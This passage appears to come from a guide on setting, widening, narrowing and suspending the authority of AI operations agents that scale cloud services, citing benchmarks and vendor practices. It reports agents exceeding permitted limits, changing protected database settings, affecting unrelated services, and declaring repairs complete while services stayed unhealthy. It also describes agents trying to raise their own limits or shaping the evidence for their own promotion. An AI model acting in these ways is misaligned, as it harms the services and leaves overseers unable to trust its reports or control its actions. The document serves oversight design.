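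These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that scales an online shop's checkout is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an agent could count if it acts as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or an electricity supply.

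Singapore's guidance covers agents more directly but is not binding. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, advises companies to require human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regularly auditing whether human oversight still works and monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond.

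## Widening, narrowing and suspending an agent's range

Engineers set a pre-approved range based on what they know about the agent and the service at the time. As they learn more, they may want to widen or narrow it, and in a bad outage they may need to stop the agent at once.

### Who may change the limits

The engineers who run the checkout service should control its range of 8 to 24 instances, because they know about the database and have to deal with any outage. The agent must not be able to change the range. An agent that is working towards 30 instances and gets an error at 24 may try to raise the limit without any bad intent, because it treats the limit as another setting to fix. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on broken services and recorded 57 failures in which the agent changed the right setting but exceeded the permitted bound.

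An agent can also move a limit indirectly. If the engineers recalculated the range every month from the service's past instance counts, a few approved requests for 28 instances would raise the ceiling to 28 without anyone deciding to raise it.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a rule that prevents this. A person fixes an outer boundary when granting authority. Within that boundary, the agent's active authority may shrink at any time and may grow when the evidence meets preset conditions, but only a new grant from a person can move the boundary. The shop could start a new agent with 10 to 18 instances inside an outer boundary of 8 to 24. Even if a good record seemed to support 8 to 30, the agent would get 8 to 24.

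Their reason is that an agent's test results, error counts and logs often come from the same session that would receive more authority, so the agent could help produce the evidence for widening its own range. A good record also shows little beyond competence. An agent that has scaled the service well for months may still obey an instruction that an attacker plants in a log.

Narrowing an agent's range needs less protection than widening it, because an unnecessary restriction usually causes only some delay. Any on-call engineer or an automatic rule could narrow the range, but a second engineer should review any change that widens it.

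### Google's five autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, which differ in how much of an incident people still handle.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Monitors | Investigate, decide and act |
| 1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests causes | Decide and act |
| 2, partial | Also carries out repairs | Approve each repair |
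| 3, high | Also decides, in specific, well-defined cases | Handle new kinds of incident |
| 4, full | Plans several steps, and changes or undoes them if they don't work | Nothing during the incident |

An agent can work at different levels for different changes. The checkout agent is at level 3 for counts from 8 to 24 and at level 2 for counts from 25 to 40. Google's AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. If the AI Operator can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it hands the incident and its whole investigation to an engineer, so the engineer doesn't have to start again.

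Level 1 requires little more than having the tools and using them. At level 2, engineers need confidence in the agent's proposals and a safe way to carry them out. Level 3 requires much stronger evidence because nobody checks the change beforehand. Level 4 requires an agent that can manage a complicated incident from start to finish.

Under Google's method, progressive authorisation, an agent starts at level 2 and moves up only for a bounded type of case, after sustained and statistically significant success on incidents whose correct repairs experts have confirmed. Google also tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A repair counts as correct only if its details match exactly, so "roll back" isn't enough without the right program and version. This test could be too strict for scaling. If an engineer chose 18 checkout instances and the agent proposed 19, both might work, but the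 agent would fail the test. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the success rate or the number of cases that a promotion requires.

### Azure's two modes

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a simpler arrangement for Azure SRE Agent. In review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and then reports it. Operators choose a mode for each incident response plan and scheduled task. Review mode requires approval for scaling commands, but not for sending emails or posting messages.

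By default, a new agent starts in review mode, but a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode. The agent's own mode applies only where a plan or task has none, so a plan might scale checkout without approval even though the agent's settings page shows "Review". But according to an older Microsoft page, response plans start in review mode and can't have more autonomy than the agent's mode allows. The shop's engineers should check the setting on every plan.

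Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents. It also advises operators to start in review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the triggers whose proposals they always approve.

### What two to four weeks can show

If the checkout agent makes five proposals a day and all of them turn out well, it accumulates 70 successful cases in two weeks and 140 in four. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3 ÷ n.

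| Cases without a failure | Time at five a day | Highest likely failure rate | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 weeks | About 4% | One every 5 days |
| 140 | 4 weeks | About 2% | One every 9 days |
| 300 | 2 months | 1% | One every 20 days |
| 3,000 | 20 months | 0.1% | One every 200 days |

Whether a 2 percent failure rate is good enough depends on what a mistake would cost. If a review costs $50 and catches 60 percent of mistakes, then at that rate the agent should ask before removing a few spare instances only if a wrong removal would cost more than about $4,200. A slow checkout loses that much in 14 minutes. Four clean weeks could therefore justify letting the agent remove instances without asking at night, but not at the evening peak. Additions within the range cost so little that the agent doesn't need such a record to make them.

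The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 140 proposals came from 20 incidents, and the agent repeated the same judgement throughout each incident, there would be only about 20 independent cases, and the bound would be about 15 percent.

A more serious problem is that Microsoft's advice relies on counting approvals, which show only that somebody agreed to a change beforehand. Suppose seven of the 140 proposals were wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of mistakes would almost certainly refuse at least one, but one who catches 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, would have a 36 percent chance of approving all seven. In that case, the record would look perfect and the operator would switch the trigger to autonomous mode.

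Engineers should count a case as a success only after they have checked the result. Removing capacity in the afternoon may look harmless until the evening, so they might wait until the next peak has passed and confirm that the service could have survived losing a zone. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for these checks. In 595 of Fu and colleagues' trials, the agent made only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of those it declared the work complete.

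Even a real recovery doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found that agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired the fault in 22 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, and others kept trying until something worked. Such repairs belong in the record, but they are weak evidence of how the agent will handle the next incident, when the same symptom may have a different cause.

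### When the record stops applying

Changing an agent's model can make its past record almost useless for predicting how it will perform. Using the same tasks and the same software around the model, Fu and colleagues measured average success rates of 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 39 percent for GPT-6 Sol. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran one agent design with two models. With Kimi K2.5, there were about 50 percent more failed and slow requests than if the agent had done nothing, while with GPT-5.6 Luna there were about 6 percent fewer.

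The service can change too. A new release may reduce the load each checkout instance can handle, or a monitoring change may remove a measurement the agent relied on. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats promotion as a reversible operational decision rather than a permanent property of the model. Under its approach, the agent returns to shadow mode after a significant change, investigating live alerts but changing nothing until new tests support restoring its previous authority.

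If the checkout agent had to start again after every weekly release, it would always be on probation. Zhang and Zhang avoid this by having each grant list the kinds of change after which it remains valid. For example, the checkout agent could keep its range after a release that passes its load test, but not after getting a new model or tool. They also point out that the task can change while the agent stays the same, so an agent that has only handled ordinary traffic hasn't qualified to manage the launch of a new shop.

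Rare conditions are hard to cover because a short record of incidents may not include any. If one incident in 100 is unusual, a record of 140 incidents has about a one-in-four chance of including no unusual ones. Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS, a research system for repairing cloud services, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS both diagnosed and repaired 63.7 percent of problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 17.9 percent of problems with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and overloads that continue after their cause is gone. Claude Code did so for 60.8 percent of the older problems and 28.2 percent of the new ones.

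People also forget what they have authorised. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents involving agents, describes grants that stay in force after the original conditions change. Of 44 such incidents, 28 involved agents with greater autonomy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for continuous checks and automatic revocation. The shop could make the agent's range lapse every three months unless an engineer renews it. If the range lapses, changes should need approval, because refusing them all would leave the shop short of instances when someone forgot to renew.

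### How reliable operations agents are now

The 2025 benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench test whether agents can repair faults in live practice systems. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported the early results below, using GPT-4o. The 2026 benchmarks are harder and define success differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones.

| Benchmark | What the agents faced | Best repair rate |
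|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab, with STRATUS | 13 problems | 69.2% |
| ITBench, with STRATUS | 18 problems | 50.0% |
| SREGym (May 2026) | 90 problems, some with several faults | 78.5% |
| SRE-Marathon (September 2026) | About 60 overlapping faults per run | 2.4% |
| Incident-Arena (October 2026) | 20 problems, with checks that the repair is safe and lasts | 64.3% |

Newer models have made the older problems much easier. On 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, Clark and colleagues measured a repair rate of 83.3 percent for STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight of the 18 ITBench problems were also too easy to begin with, because an agent could clear them just by restarting the failing instances. A restart wouldn't repair a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

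Much of STRATUS's success comes from an undo mechanism. Before a repair, it records the state of the system and scores its severity from the number of alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. It then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity is higher afterwards, STRATUS reverses the changes and tries another plan; otherwise it keeps them. In one example, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. On AIOpsLab, Chen and colleagues found that STRATUS solved nine problems with this mechanism, three when it retried without undoing its failed attempts, and two when it had only one attempt.

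The guarantee depends on the agent being able to undo its actions exactly and on nothing else changing the system in the meantime. Neither condition fully holds for the checkout service. If the agent removes instances by mistake, their replacements take four minutes to start, and undoing the removal doesn't recover the sales lost in that time. An autoscaler or an engineer may also change the instance count during a repair.

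Scores on SRE-Marathon are low partly because the test is demanding. Faults arrive throughout an hour and last between four and twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if it works before the fault ends. The tests used relatively cheap models, and a fixed set of rules with no language model had the best repair rate. Tian and colleagues also found that several agents left customers worse off than if they had done nothing, and that up to 35 percent of one agent's interventions affected services outside the incident it was meant to fix.

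Incident-Arena gives the clearest evidence of what limits can prevent. In 448 of 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit. Most of these settings were in a different part of the system from the fault, and 51 were protected database settings. In 38 trials, the agent had already completed the repair when it raised the number of database connections above the ceiling. An enforcement point with the right limits would have blocked those changes.

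Limits would not have prevented the other common failures. In 782 cases the repair didn't survive a restart or the next trigger, and in 756 the agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy. Giving the models more time to reason barely helped, with eight models averaging 39.2 percent on their lowest reasoning setting and 43.8 percent on their highest.

People still do some of this work much more safely than automated systems. In DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of cases, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9 percent.

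These benchmarks contain faults chosen for their difficulty, so their failure rates don't apply to an everyday change from 12 checkout instances to 14. But they suggest that a 5 percent error rate is optimistic for an agent repairing an unfamiliar fault. At 5 percent, asking about a repair to the slow checkout is worthwhile when a mistake could cost more than $97,500. If a third of the agent's proposals were wrong, that threshold would fall to about $14,000.

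### Evidence from production

Much less evidence comes from real services. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems based on language models. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight restrictions. Neither of those two had a controlled comparison of results in production.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that every report of an operations agent in production came from the company that built it, with no independent replication. For one system, DualLane, the reported figure was 7.1 percent agent-induced errors after more than a year. If that means 7.1 percent of its actions, a similar agent would have less than a 1 percent chance of making 70 proposals without an error. An engineer who saw 70 straight approvals for such an agent should first suspect that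 reviewers had missed errors.

Google reports that two tools shortened the average time from the start of an incident to its mitigation. One suggests a likely cause to the engineer on call, and it cut that time by 10 percent in controlled comparisons. The other builds a dashboard for each incident, and it cut the time by about 44 percent for the incidents it supports. Both tools help people to investigate, which is level 1. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they give no comparable figure for the repairs it makes alone. The results are a good reason to use agents for investigation, but they provide very little evidence about how wide a scaling range should be.

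### When to narrow the range

After an error, the engineers should find out which kind of change went wrong. If the agent removed checkout instances because it misread low processor use, removals should need approval until someone fixes the cause. Additions can continue, since they didn't depend on the same mistake. But if the agent reached 45 instances despite the hard limit of 40, the enforcement point has failed, and the engineers should suspend all the agent's changes because its other limits may not work either.

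One failure in 140 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 2 percent to a little over 3. The count alone is therefore a weak reason to narrow the range, and the cause of the failure matters more. If the agent misread a measurement, it will probably do so again under the same conditions.

Frequent refusals are another warning. In the slow checkout example, a reviewer refuses about 8 percent of all requests, counting right and wrong requests together. At that rate, five or more refusals in 20 requests would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time, so the engineers could treat five refusals as a signal to investigate. They should read the reasons for the refusals before narrowing the agent's range. If most refusals concern the database, the agent may only need to see how many connections are free.

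In a large outage, an agent is more likely to misread what is happening. One of Tian and colleagues' agents fully handled 16.7 percent of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7 percent in runs with ten, and none in runs with about sixty. The runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not fully explain the decline. Google's execution service can require approval for a single risky request, but in a large outage it may be simpler to require approval for a whole class of changes.

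For the checkout service, that class should be removing instances. Adding instances, up to 24, should usually stay automatic unless the database is failing and more instances would add to its load.

A narrower range also has to apply to changes already waiting. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an agent's authority a version number that goes up with every change. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under version 41. Before the order leaves the queue, market conditions change and the agent's trading limit falls, which creates version 42. The enforcement point rejects the old order, and the agent has to request permission again. Shajari tested this only with simulated trades.

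### Emergency suspension

Google gives its engineers a "Red Button", a set of emergency controls in the service that carries out agents' repairs. Engineers can pause every action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw level 3 autonomy everywhere, so that each repair needs approval again. Pausing and blocking suit an agent that is doing damage, while withdrawing level 3 suits an outage in which the agents still give useful advice but engineers don't want them to act alone.

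Pausing an agent can leave a repair half finished. The pause should therefore trigger a list of unfinished repairs, showing the steps already taken, so that an engineer can complete or reverse each one.

The switch that suspends an agent should be in the enforcement point, outside the agent's program. If another tool restarted a suspended agent, as happened with Reddit's autoscaler, the enforcement point would still refuse the agent's changes. Suspending the agent shouldn't stop the ordinary autoscaler, though, or the service could run short of instances as traffic grew.

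On Azure, switching the agent's global mode from autonomous to review may not stop all of its changes. According to Microsoft, a scheduled task keeps its own mode, so a task in autonomous mode would continue making changes. In an emergency, a rule that denies the agent use of its scaling tools is a better way to stop it from scaling.

Any engineer on call should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone, but restoring its range should take the same review as widening it. The engineers should test the suspend switch on a quiet day, while a repair is in progress, because an untested switch could fail in an outage, as Gitter's setup scripts did.
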